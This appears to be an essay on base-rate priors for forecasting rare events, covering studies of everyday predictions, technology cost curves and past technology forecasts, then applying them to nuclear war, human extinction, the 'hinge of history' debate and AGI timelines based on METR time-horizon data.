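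The drawbacks don't depend only on contrived bets. BSPS's *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability* describes a study in which simulated players used either precise or imprecise methods to make decisions about a series of yes-or-no trials with an unknown chance of success. The researchers found a conflict between representing ignorance faithfully and deciding well that went far beyond the failure to learn, and they called it the "ambiguity dilemma".

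Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, analysed 888,328 forecasts of geopolitical events and found that rounding them to coarse categories made them less accurate. Those forecasters could often draw on recent events and similar cases, and the outcomes came soon enough to score. Nobody can score forecasts of AGI in the same way, so the result gives little support for the decimal place in 7.3%, but it does count against replacing 8% with a phrase such as "fairly unlikely". A forecaster can keep the number and say how far another hour's thought, or a different reference class, would be likely to move it.

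## Tests on outcomes that are already known

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI yet, but researchers can test the same kinds of prior on questions whose answers are known. They have done so with everyday quantities such as life spans, with the costs of technologies, and with old predictions.

### Guessing a total from a part

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, asked students to predict a total from a single number, such as how much a film will take in all if it has taken $10 million so far, or how long a pharaoh will reign in all if he has ruled for 11 years. A group of 208 students and a group of 142 each answered five such questions, one of which was the same for both groups. The number given in each question varied from student to student, so some predicted the life span of an 18-year-old man and others that of a 96-year-old man.

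The researchers compared the median answers with predictions they calculated from real records, including the takings of 5,302 films and the terms of 2,150 members of the US House of Representatives. They used the real distribution of totals as the prior and updated it as Gott does, assuming that the part was seen at a random moment. Each prediction was the median of the resulting distribution.

The best guess depends on the shape of the prior. If the prior density for the total T is proportional to 1/T^γ, the forecast is a Pareto curve with α = γ. For a part t, its median is:

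best guess = 2^(1/γ) × t

With γ = 1, Gott's log-flat prior, the best guess for the total is double the amount observed so far. Film takings follow a steeper curve, so the best guess is about 1.5 times what the film has taken so far. Life spans are roughly bell-shaped, with an average of 75 years and a standard deviation of 16, so the best guess is about 75 for a man of 18 or 39 and a little above his current age for a man of 96. Doubling would give 36 for the 18-year-old and 192 for the 96-year-old.

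For life spans, film takings, film lengths, poem lengths and terms in the House, Griffiths and Tenenbaum could not distinguish the students' median answers from the best predictions. The answers followed a different curve for each quantity, so a single uninformative prior could not have produced them.

The students did worse at predicting how long pharaohs reigned. They were right to add a fixed number of years to the time already served, but they added too many. When the researchers asked another 35 students how long a pharaoh typically reigned, the median answer was 30 years, while the curve fitted to the real reigns has a median of about 16. The table shows the total reign, in years, that each prior predicts.

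| Years ruled so far | Real distribution | Students' prior | Doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 13.4 | 2 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 15.4 | 6 |
| 7 | 13.5 | 19.4 | 14 |
| 11 | 17.5 | 23.4 | 22 |
| 23 | 29.5 | 35.4 | 46 |

The students' prior is always about six years too high. Doubling comes closer in four of the five rows, although it is off by 17 years in the last. So a prior with the right shape can lose its advantage if its scale is wrong by a factor of two, and Davidson's margin for his first-trial probability is wider than that.

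Critics have questioned whether the students predicted as well as the results suggest. Each result is the median of roughly 25 to 40 answers, and Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in a reply also called *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, ask in their subtitle whether the wisdom belongs to individuals or to crowds. A median can be accurate even when many of the individual answers are not. Suppose each student remembered one man who had lived past 18 and gave his age at death. About a third of the answers would be below 59 or above 91, but the median would still be about 75. Marcus and Davis (2013) question a wider set of claims that human inference is close to optimal, including those about everyday predictions.

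Griffiths (2012) accepts that such a claim needs strong constraints. The 2006 study had these constraints for the five subjects where the students did well, because the priors came from public records and the researchers adjusted nothing to fit the answers. The researchers had no agreed record of how long people wait on hold, so they worked backwards from the students' answers, which implied a total wait about a third longer than the time already spent on hold. Working backwards reveals what the students believed about waiting, but not whether they were right.

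The students had also watched many films to the end and known of many people who had died. Nobody has comparable experience of large research projects, and the best-known examples are the ones that succeeded, like those behind the 75-year median in Davidson's list. A forecaster of AGI is therefore more like a student guessing about pharaohs than one guessing about life spans, but with even less information available, because historians know how long pharaohs ruled.

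### Cost curves

Once a technology is on sale, its price leaves a record. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and tested forecasts on the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They treat the logarithm of the cost as a *random walk with drift*:

log cost next year = log cost this year + trend + random shock

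The trend is the same every year, so without shocks the cost would fall by a constant percentage, as in Moore's law. The shocks accumulate because each year starts where the last one ended. Fitting a straight line through the whole record treats the shocks as temporary, and so understates how far a cost can drift from its trend.

The forecaster averages the last m yearly changes and extends that average τ years ahead. The forecast can go wrong through shocks still to come and through a misjudged trend. Farmer and Lafond show that the expected squared error, in units of the variance of one year's shock, is:

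(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from future shocks. The term τ²/m comes from the error in the trend. It grows with the square of the horizon because the forecaster repeats the same mistake every year. The factor in front allows for estimating the size of the shocks from a short record. The table gives the square root of the formula, which is the typical error in multiples of a typical yearly shock.

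| Years ahead | From 5 yearly changes | From 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14 | 7.2 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by forecasting from each past year in turn, with the later data hidden. This gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only five yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Shocks tend to come in runs, so a year of unusually fast progress is often followed by another. Farmer and Lafond added one number, the same for every technology, to represent this, and the model then matched the errors at almost every horizon.

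They chose that number, 0.63, to fit the errors it explains, and the average of the estimates from individual technologies was only 0.25, so the model may not be exactly right. There is also some evidence that costs fell more slowly than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years. But longer records gave better forecasts, at least up to the 16 yearly changes in their main comparison, which suggests the trends were fairly stable.

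Most of the records have fewer than 20 yearly figures, too few to test a forecasting method on any one technology. Farmer and Lafond therefore pool the technologies, dividing each forecast error by the size of that technology's own shocks. The scaled errors follow roughly the same distribution for all the technologies, so a forecaster can use that distribution for a new one. The trend still comes from the technology's own data. Their solar panel forecast, for example, uses 33 years of solar prices and takes from the other technologies only the estimate of how much one year's shock carries over into the next.

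A forecaster with no price record for a technology could also borrow the trend from other technologies. Of the 53 technologies, 48 became cheaper by between 1% and 11% a year. The other five (transistors, memory chips, hard drives, laser diodes and DNA sequencing) became cheaper by 30% to 57% a year. All four that the paper classes as hardware are in the fast group, while the prices of the four energy technologies fell by only 4% to 10% a year. A forecaster who knows only that a new technology exists should expect its price to fall by a few per cent a year, but one who knows that it is computer hardware should expect a fall of a third or more. Faster trends also came with larger shocks, so the hardware forecast should have a wider margin of error.

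This prior has a selection problem like the one in lists of finished projects. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies, a fifth of the total, because they showed no clear improvement. One was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Leaving them out makes sense in a study of how steadily costs fall, but a forecaster who doesn't know whether a new technology will get cheaper has to include them.

The solar forecast has a wide range despite the long price record. Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013, after falling by about 10% a year since 1980. The model's middle forecast for 2030 is about $0.15 in 2013 dollars, with a 95% range from about $0.02 to $1.13, and it gives a 5% chance that the price will be no lower than in 2013. Expert forecasts have not always been more accurate. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about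 three for several decades.

The same method can estimate how likely one technology is to be cheaper than another in a given year. Suppose a rival cost a third as much as solar in 2013 and its price never changes. Solar then has an even chance of being cheaper in 2024 and a 72% chance in 2030. This forecasts an event that had not happened when the record ended, but it depends on knowing the price gap and how fast it was closing. An invention that doesn't exist has no price, so a forecaster needs another measure of progress toward it, which for AI might be test scores.

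### Scoring old predictions

Archives of old predictions cover many more kinds of event, including inventions. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine features of technology forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The work came out of a project for the US Department of Defense. According to New Space Economy's *Bryce Tech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), analysts on that project checked 310 forecasts and later extended the check to 1,055, out of 2,279 they found in 300 documents.

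Open Philanthropy then paid for a study of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, collected 769 predictions from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000 and could check 435 of them. Both studies count a forecast as a success if the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast horizon, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeds if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

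Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 predictions about the army technology of 2020 from five 1990s sources, one of them a novel, and asked ten senior army scientists whether each technology existed yet. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel rate 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had described in 1967 as very likely.

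| Study | Horizon | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | up to 10 years | 38% to 39% |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 years or more | 14% |
| Mullins | 10 years | 34% |
| Mullins | 11 to 20 years | 33% |
| Mullins | more than 20 years | 36% |
| Albright | 33 years | under 50% |
| Kott and Perconti | 20 to 30 years | 76% |

Much of the difference comes from the scoring. Under the 30% rule, a forecast fails if the event happens too early or too late. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as correct if the technology existed by the target date in any developed country, even if only as a tested prototype. They also removed conditions, so "possible if research succeeds" became a plain prediction. The 30% rule makes distant forecasts easier to get right, since it allows an error of three years either way at ten years and nine at thirty. Mullins's flat success rates therefore don't show that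 forecasters are as precise about the distant future as about the next decade.

The forecasting method mattered more than the horizon in Mullins's data. The second column of the table below gives the share of forecasts that succeeded, and the third gives the share of events that had happened at all when Mullins checked, excluding a dozen extreme cases.

| Method | Succeeded | Happened at all |
|---|---|---|
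| Extending measured trends | 48% | 67% |
| Extending trends by judgement | 41% | 69% |
| Computer or mathematical models | 38% | 59% |
| Scenarios and games | 30% | 50% |
| Asking experts | 16% | 33% |

Fye and colleagues found that expert forecasts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, and forecasts based on measured trends were best at predicting when. In Mullins's longer-range data, the expert forecasts did worst on both. But this is weak evidence against experts in general, because nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND Corporation report. All the judgement-based trend forecasts also came from one NASA document, so the study can't separate the effect of a method from the effects of who used it and which questions they chose.

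Mullins also concludes that every method beats an uninformed guess, which she calculates would succeed 21% of the time. Her statistical test assumed that each method was at least as good as a guess, and the data did not contradict this, but that doesn't show that any method was better. The results for the first four methods in the table are strong enough to support her conclusion anyway, but the results for experts, who did slightly worse than the guess, are not.

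The 21% is doubtful because it depends on an assumed range of dates in which a guess could fall. Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, doesn't find this benchmark convincing. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he reviews this literature and concludes that little can be learned from it. Some forecasts are too vague to score, such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. When the blogger Dan Luu assessed well-known futurists, he also found John Naisbitt's predictions too vague to score, and he gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3%.

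Precise forecasts can be hard to score too. A 1972 forecast put the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000. The true figure that year was about 370, and it passed 380 about five years later. The forecast got the level wrong, but it counts as a success when scored on its date, because the 30% rule allows an error of about eight years. Mullins scored every forecast on its date. Partly for this reason, Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, an older copy of Muehlhauser's review, warns against drawing major conclusions from the study.

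For someone choosing a prior, the most serious limitation of these studies is that the forecasters seldom gave probabilities. A forecaster whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they were 50% confident, but overconfident if they were 90% confident. The studies also don't count technologies that nobody predicted, which Kott and Perconti consider as serious a failure as a wrong prediction. A 76% success rate also depends on how hard the predictions were, and an army officer writing in the 1990s could see many future weapons already in development.

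Some forecasting tournaments avoid these problems, but they cover much shorter periods. In the Good Judgment Project, where volunteers gave probabilities for world events, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance about a year before a question closed. The best forecasters, called superforecasters, did much better than chance and were roughly as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. Most of the project's forecasts looked only one to six months ahead.

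In the archives, predictions about computing and communications were repeatedly more accurate than predictions about other technologies. Kott and Perconti's scientists gave predictions about sensing, communications and computing an average score of 0.87, against 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Kott and Perconti also report that about 80% of the 1967 predictions about computers and communications were right. Albright attributes this to the steady trends that the costs and capabilities of these technologies were already following in 1967. This explanation agrees with Farmer and Lafond's results and with the success of measured trends in Mullins's table, and it suggests that a visible trend helps a forecaster more than expertise does.

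### Testing the rule on past projects

None of these studies tests a semi-informative prior. Davidson proposed testing one by looking at what people in 1920 expected of the century ahead. Someone could list the ambitious goals in documents of the time, set a first-trial probability without using hindsight, and count how many of the goals had been achieved by 2020. Such a list would include the failures that Davidson's list of 11 advances leaves out.

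Mullins's data allow a rough version of this test, starting in 1964. Of the 58 expert forecasts left after removing extreme cases, nearly all from the RAND report, 19 had come true by 2018, which is 33%. With one virtual success and yearly trials, the share that should have succeeded within 54 years is:

| First-trial probability | Expected share after 54 years |
|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 98% |
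| 1/50 | 52% |
| 1/100 | 35% |
| 1/300 | 15% |
| 1/1,000 | 5% |

The observed share corresponds to a first-trial probability of about 1/110. Laplace's rule fails badly, as it did on Davidson's list, but this sample includes events that never happened.

The figure of 1/110 is probably too high for a project like AGI. The experts were listing developments they expected, and many were far less ambitious than AGI. A few may have existed already, since the list included a light rocket weapon for soldiers and the bazooka dates from 1942. Work on others had begun well before 1964, so they had longer than 54 years to succeed. Mullins could check only some of the predictions, and the vague ones she left out may have had a different success rate. So 1/110 is better read as a rough ceiling for AGI. It is close to 1/100, the top of Davidson's range, and does not show how much lower the right number is.

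## Nuclear war, human extinction and the most influential century

Forecasters also apply these priors to events that nobody is trying to bring about. Davidson thinks the semi-informative rule can in principle handle any event that has no known date or deadline and whose yearly probability is very uncertain, such as a socialist revolution in the United States. Nuclear war and human extinction both fit this description, but no research field is working towards them, so the starting probability can't come from the records of past projects.

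### Nuclear war

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb in 1949, which made nuclear war between two countries possible. By the start of 2026, 77 years had passed without one. Laplace's rule therefore gives a 1/79 chance of nuclear war in 2026, but this result depends on starting with a 50% chance for 1949.

A better starting point is how often the strongest countries used to fight all-out wars with each other. Two world wars began in the hundred years before 1949, which suggests about 1/50 a year. If that prior is given the weight of one virtual success, 77 failures lower it to 1/127. Someone who thinks nuclear weapons deter such wars would start lower, perhaps at 1/300.

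| Method | Chance of war in 2026 | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 1/79 | 39% |
| Starting at 1/50 | 1/127 | 28% |
| Starting at 1/300 | 1/377 | 12% |
| Cuban missile crisis alone | 1/230 to 1/150 | 20% to 28% |

The last row uses different evidence. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy put the odds of war at "somewhere between one out of three and even", as quoted in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019). After 13 quiet years, Laplace's rule would have given 1962 a 1/15 chance of war, and the rule that starts at 1/50 would have given 1/63. Both rules ignore crises, so they treat 1962 as one more peaceful year.

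A forecaster can instead multiply the frequency of crises by the chance that a crisis leads to war. If Kennedy was right, the chance of war in 1962 was between a third and a half. Averaged over 77 years, that is 1/230 to 1/150 a year, and other crises and false alarms would add to it. This is close to the estimate that starts at 1/50, but it depends on Kennedy's judgement. The peaceful outcome is little evidence for or against that judgement, since peace was at least as likely as war on his odds.

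### Human extinction

Causing human extinction is much harder than starting a war. According to the paper *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce.

The record of human survival is also much longer, because anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use this to put an upper bound on the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes. They assume a constant extinction rate, μ, so the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt), and calculate how likely 200,000 years of survival would be at each rate.

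If the yearly risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000, humanity would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving its roughly 200,000 years, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 the chance would have been 10%, so the true risk is probably lower still. If the count starts with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the yearly risk that gives a 10% chance of survival falls to 1 in 870,000.

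This method needs no prior, and adding one of the usual priors would not weaken the limit. With a uniform prior on the yearly risk, 200,000 years of survival leave a 10% chance that the risk exceeds 1 in 87,000. With a log-uniform prior between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000, the chance is only 0.6%. The long record makes high rates unlikely under either prior, but it can't show how far below the limit the true rate lies, so an upper limit is much easier to establish than a forecast.

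The record of human survival could still mislead, because nobody can observe a history in which humans died out early. If humans always needed 200,000 years to develop science, anyone able to date fossils would look back on at least 200,000 years of survival, whatever the risk had been. That much survival would therefore be no evidence about the risk. Spiegel and Turner allowed for the same effect in their study of the origin of life.

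Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this matters. Their simplest model assumes that the ability to study the past arises by chance at a constant rate. Even if it would normally take billions of years to arise, the 10% limit only loosens from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000, because a high extinction rate leaves time only for species that develop the ability early. If extinction typically took 1,000 years and developing the ability took a million, the few species that developed it would do so after about 1,000 years on average. Humans have a much longer history, so a high extinction rate is unlikely.

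The limit fails only if developing science early is almost impossible. In one of the models, which requires 16 steps in sequence, humanity's survival record is no evidence against a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 14,000. But under that model, humans also have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of developing science within their first 10,000 years, an estimate the researchers consider far too confident. Artwork and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago, so the pace of development can vary a lot.

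Evidence from other species is less subject to this bias, because their extinctions had little effect on whether humans would develop science. The highest fossil-based estimate the paper cites for mammals is a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 560,000 per species. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Both figures correspond to yearly risks well below the upper limit for modern humans.

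The limit applies only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen. At least two countries have had nuclear weapons for only 0.04% of the 200,000 years. For the 77 years since 1949, the same method gives a 10% limit of about 3% a year, which is too high to be reassuring. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction. With Kennedy's lower odds, the risk of extinction in 1962 would have been 1 in 3,000, almost five times their most cautious limit on the natural risk.

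The record of humanity's past survival is more useful for natural risks that modern life has made worse. For a natural disease to pose a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 1,000, modern conditions such as air travel would have to have multiplied the natural risk at least 14 times. No such comparison is possible for an engineered virus, because our ancestors never faced one.

### The most influential century

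The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". People who agree usually think either that the risk of extinction is unusually high now, or that some technology, such as superhuman AI, will soon let whoever controls it fix their values permanently. William MacAskill argued against Parfit's claim in a 2019 post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, and revised the argument in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020). He measures a time's influence by how much good someone could expect to do by spending a fixed amount of resources directly at that time. How influential the present is therefore affects whether altruists should spend their money now or invest it for later generations.

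MacAskill sets the prior by treating each person as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. If 100 trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. Raising this to 1 in 10 would take evidence that multiplies the odds by about 10 million. A medical trial that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance multiplies them by about three. The arguments that we live at the hinge of history are informal, and MacAskill doubts that they are anywhere near strong enough. He thinks anyone who concludes this should first suspect their own reasoning, just as someone who dealt a pack of cards in perfect order would suspect that nobody had shuffled it.

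Toby Ord replied in the comments on MacAskill's post that the prior should fall over time, because extinction or a permanent fixing of values can happen only once and an early occurrence rules out later ones. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If none of those was decisive, Laplace's rule gives this century a chance of about 1 in 2,000. Ord prefers to count people instead of centuries. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raises the chance to about 1 in 20, or 1 in 40 with the Jeffreys prior.

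The table compares Laplace's rule with a prior that spreads belief evenly over a million centuries, a figure from MacAskill's original post.

| Chance that the decisive century is | Uniform prior | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| One of the first 2,000 | 0.2% | 99.95% |
| The 2,001st, as judged at the start | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 4,000,000 |
| The 2,001st, if it was none of the first 2,000 | 1 in 998,000 | 1 in 2,002 |

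Before any centuries have passed, Laplace's rule assigns the present century a lower chance than the uniform prior does. That chance becomes much higher only if nothing decisive happens in the first 2,000 centuries, an outcome to which the rule itself assigns a probability of 1 in 2,001. Ord conceded that this counts against his prior but did not think it ruled the prior out.

Another commenter asked what would happen if the forecaster put a hyperprior over several such rules. With equal initial weights on the table's two priors, 2,000 quiet centuries reduce the weight on Laplace's rule to 0.05%. The combined chance for this century is then about 1 in 800,000, compared with 1 in 4,000 if the weights stay fixed. Ord agreed that updating the weights could lessen or remove the advantage he had claimed.

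MacAskill objected mainly to the rule itself. Its result depends heavily on the start date. This century's chance is about 1 in 5 if the count starts with the Industrial Revolution and 1 in 2 million if it starts with the first mammals. The rule also fails for other superlatives. The first person would have had to give themselves a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if they knew billions would follow. Ord replied that he would use the rule only when the future population is radically uncertain or when an early event prevents later ones.

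MacAskill also objected that the rule gives the same probability to a permanent fixing of values as to a permanent fixing of fascist values, although the second is only one form of the first. Ord's answer, similar to Davidson's repair, was that the forecaster should first judge how long it would take for the chance of each kind of event to reach 50%, and then use Laplace's method only to update on the failures.

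| Centuries expected for a 50% chance | Chance of none in 2,000 centuries | Chance this century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Laplace) | 0.05% | 1 in 2,002 |
| 100 | 4.8% | 1 in 2,101 |
| 10,000 | 83% | 1 in 12,001 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.8% | 1 in 1,002,001 |

The record is strong evidence against the first row and fairly strong evidence against the second. It barely distinguishes between the last two, although their forecasts differ by a factor of more than 80. Choosing between them requires a view about how often to expect decisive events.

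MacAskill's claim also includes a vast future, which makes it much less probable. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that people who believe in the hinge usually fear that humanity will die out soon. Suppose there is a 10% chance that only ten centuries remain and a 90% chance that a million do. The prior that this is the most influential century still to come is then about 1%, the average over the two cases, and almost all of it comes from the short future. Using the expected number of centuries, about 900,000, would wrongly give a prior of 1 in 900,000. MacAskill had already accepted that the prior depends on how long civilisation lasts. He focuses on the joint claim because, if the hinge view is right, wise action now would probably secure a vast future.

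MacAskill's post also estimates how strong the evidence that this is the most influential century could be. Many earlier periods, such as the Reformation and the world wars, must have seemed decisive to people living through them. If people in one century in a hundred had evidence that seemed as good as ours, our evidence multiplies the odds by at most 100. This would raise a prior of 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, Ord's prior of 1 in 2,002 to about 5%, and his 1 in 20 to 84%.

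Stronger evidence would have to distinguish the present from other times. MacAskill thinks the best candidate is fast economic growth. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, there would be 10^19 economies the size of today's for every atom in the galaxy, so today's growth can't last that long. If there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls within this period of growth, and the period lasts at most 100 centuries, each century in it has at least a 0.1% chance on average. That is 1,000 times the uniform prior over a million centuries. But this argument does not favour the present century over the next few.

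MacAskill expects later people to have more influence because they will know more. An educated European in 1600 knew nothing of most threats to humanity and had moral views that now look badly wrong. Mogensen finds this trend surprising, because earlier people shape the world in which later people act, and thinks it depends on an unclear distinction between spending and investing. Better estimates of extinction risk could change MacAskill's view. If the rough figure of 1 in 3,000 for 1962 is right, a one-in-a-million chance of a decisive event in a century is far too low. He could still argue that people in a dangerous time have little influence if they can do nothing about the danger. Waiting would not settle the dispute, since another quiet century would lower Ord's estimate only from 1 in 2,002 to 1 in 2,003.

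### Miracles and alchemy

The rule used for wars and revolutions gives implausible results if it is applied to any event at all. With Davidson's central inputs for AGI, it would give a 4.2% chance that the Messiah comes by 2036, and the same chance that someone discovers the philosopher's stone, which alchemists hoped would turn lead into gold. A forecaster who applied it to 50 such events would expect about two of them to happen by 2036.

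Davidson gives the same answer as he did for ancient ambitions such as immortality. Events without a serious field or expert support need a lower starting probability, an earlier start and more weight on their being impossible. The table applies these changes step by step to turning lead into gold cheaply. Apart from the AGI inputs, the numbers are illustrative.

| Inputs | Chance from 2020 to 2036 |
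|---|---|
| Same as for AGI | 4.2% |
| Count starts 2,000 years before 2020 | 0.7% |
| First-trial probability also cut to 1/3,000 | 0.3% |
| 90% initial weight on impossibility also added | 0.02% |
| The same, with 99.9% on impossibility | 0.0002% |

Some of this answer rests on facts. Alchemy is known to be old and to lack researchers. If a trial is a 1% rise in total research, alchemy has hardly any trials left, so its forecast falls almost to zero without any judgement about whether it is possible. Davidson also points out that some events would have obvious precursors. Nobody needs a prior to rule out a large civilisation on Mars in the next few years, though one might help predict when the first clear signs of it will appear.

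The other inputs depend on judgement. Expert opinion and the existence of a serious field are good reasons to treat AGI differently from alchemy, but they don't determine whether the weight on impossibility should be 90% or 99.9%, a choice that changes the forecast a hundredfold. Someone who sincerely expects the Messiah would put little weight on impossibility, and the rule gives no reason to object. Experts can also be wrong. In 1900 most chemists thought one element could not turn into another, and by 1925 physicists had turned nitrogen into oxygen.

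For miracles, then, the method mostly reproduces common sense, because the forecaster already thinks they won't happen and chooses inputs to match. Its advantage over Laplace's rule is that the forecaster has to state those judgements, so a critic can dispute them one by one. The method adds more for events such as nuclear war, where common sense allows a wide range of starting probabilities and few people could work out unaided how much 77 years without a nuclear war should lower each one.

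## When evidence about the technology itself should take over

In Davidson's view, a forecaster can skip a semi-informative prior when the evidence it leaves out is reliable and informative. Once Apple has announced the next iPhone's release date, for example, working out a prior for it is a waste of effort. Davidson describes two common situations where this applies. In one, people can measure how far they have come towards the goal and how fast they are progressing, as with the number of transistors on a chip. In the other, clear precursors would appear long before the event, as with a city on Mars.

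Sometimes the rule doesn't apply. The next British general election has a legal deadline, but the rule's long tail gives some probability to later dates. The rule also fits poorly when a project closely resembles many finished ones that all took about the same time, because the forecaster already knows roughly how hard the project is.

When Davidson wrote, AGI had no announced date, no deadline and no close analogues. He left readers to decide whether anyone could measure progress towards it, but described how other evidence should change their forecasts. Surveys of AI researchers and Cotra's estimates of computation both suggested earlier dates than his. The economic evidence was mixed. AGI would probably speed up economic growth, and US income per head has grown so steadily for 150 years that a sharp change looks doubtful. But several models fitted to much longer records of world output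 predict faster growth this century.

### Forecasts that shrink with the calendar

Each year Davidson's isolated person receives figures on the inputs to AI research and learns that AGI has not arrived. A reader in 2021 who looked at actual AI systems might also have ruled out AGI before 2025. The simplest way to use that judgement is to count the years up to 2025 as failures in advance. When Davidson did this, his central estimate for 2036 fell from 8.0% to 4.6%.

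Under the calendar-year rule, the probability of AGI by 2036 falls because each year without AGI lowers the numerator by one and leaves the denominator unchanged. The probability was 16/379, or 4.2%, at the start of 2020, and is 9/379, or 2.4%, at the end of 2026. (Counting 2036 itself as a tenth year gives 10/380, or 2.6%.)

The estimate for the *next 16 years* has barely changed, from 4.2% at the start of 2020 to 16/386, or 4.1%, at the end of 2026.

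Over the same seven years, AI systems went from writing passable paragraphs to settling open mathematical problems. Anyone watching would have become more hopeful about 2036, but the rule's figure fell by more than 40%. The rule is working as intended, because the isolated person's bulletin contains none of this news. But 2.4% is a starting point, and nobody who follows AI should quote it as their forecast.

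### Measuring the distance to AGI

The best-known attempt to measure AI progress on one scale comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% *time horizon* as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the system completes half the time. METR pays professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI systems on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates each system's success rate to the human time. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the AI's working time, which is usually several times shorter than the human's.

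*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is a 180-fold rise in 35 months, or one doubling every 4.7 months. METR had earlier estimated one doubling every seven months from models released between 2019 and 2025.

The table extends both rates from the 12-hour figure to three possible requirements for AGI. A working year is 2,000 hours.

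| Horizon that AGI requires | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working year | around the start of 2029 | 2030 |
| Ten working years | 2030 | 2032 |
| One working year, in fields where AI now lags a thousandfold | 2032 | 2036 |

If the doubling stays steady, changing the requirement tenfold moves the date by only 16 to 23 months. Someone who fully trusted the trend would expect AGI by about 2036 at the latest and would not need a prior that puts the chance at a few per cent.

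There are good reasons not to trust it that far. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, which is why the table has a third row. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the answers, whereas most jobs involve other people and unwritten goals. METR found that AI systems do much worse when people judge the work as a whole than when an automatic test does. The human times also come from people who are new to the task, as a freelancer would be, and an employee who knows the project would need less time.

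Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in May 2025 that METR's first results revealed little about AGI, except as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. It pointed out that language models had beaten people on a reading-comprehension test by 2018 but were still useless for most tasks.

Naam made a similar case in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* in November 2026, using newer data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Between June and October, the length of task that AI could complete at an 80% success rate in OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly than extensions of METR's trend implied. Naam thinks the gap is widening. This is the strongest objection to the table because it compares the trend with real work instead of only doubting that the two match. However, four months is a short time, and workers may hand over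 harder tasks as the systems improve.

The measure also became less precise as the systems improved. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which by the same arithmetic means a doubling time of 3.5 to 5.6 months. The recent speed-up might therefore be partly noise, as Lee says. METR (2026) had already added longer tasks in January, but the newest models still failed relatively few tasks. METR now warns that any horizon above 16 hours is unreliable.

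OpenAI has proposed a different yardstick, which is how well its base models predict the next piece of unseen text. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, where lower is better, and the score has since fallen below 0.8. OpenAI's strongest models in mathematics and cybersecurity had the lowest scores, but the company says nobody could have known in advance which ability would appear at which score. Even a perfect record of these scores would not show which score corresponds to AGI.

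The score also leaves out a lot. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Those gains came from training after the text-prediction stage. Ord worries that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement.

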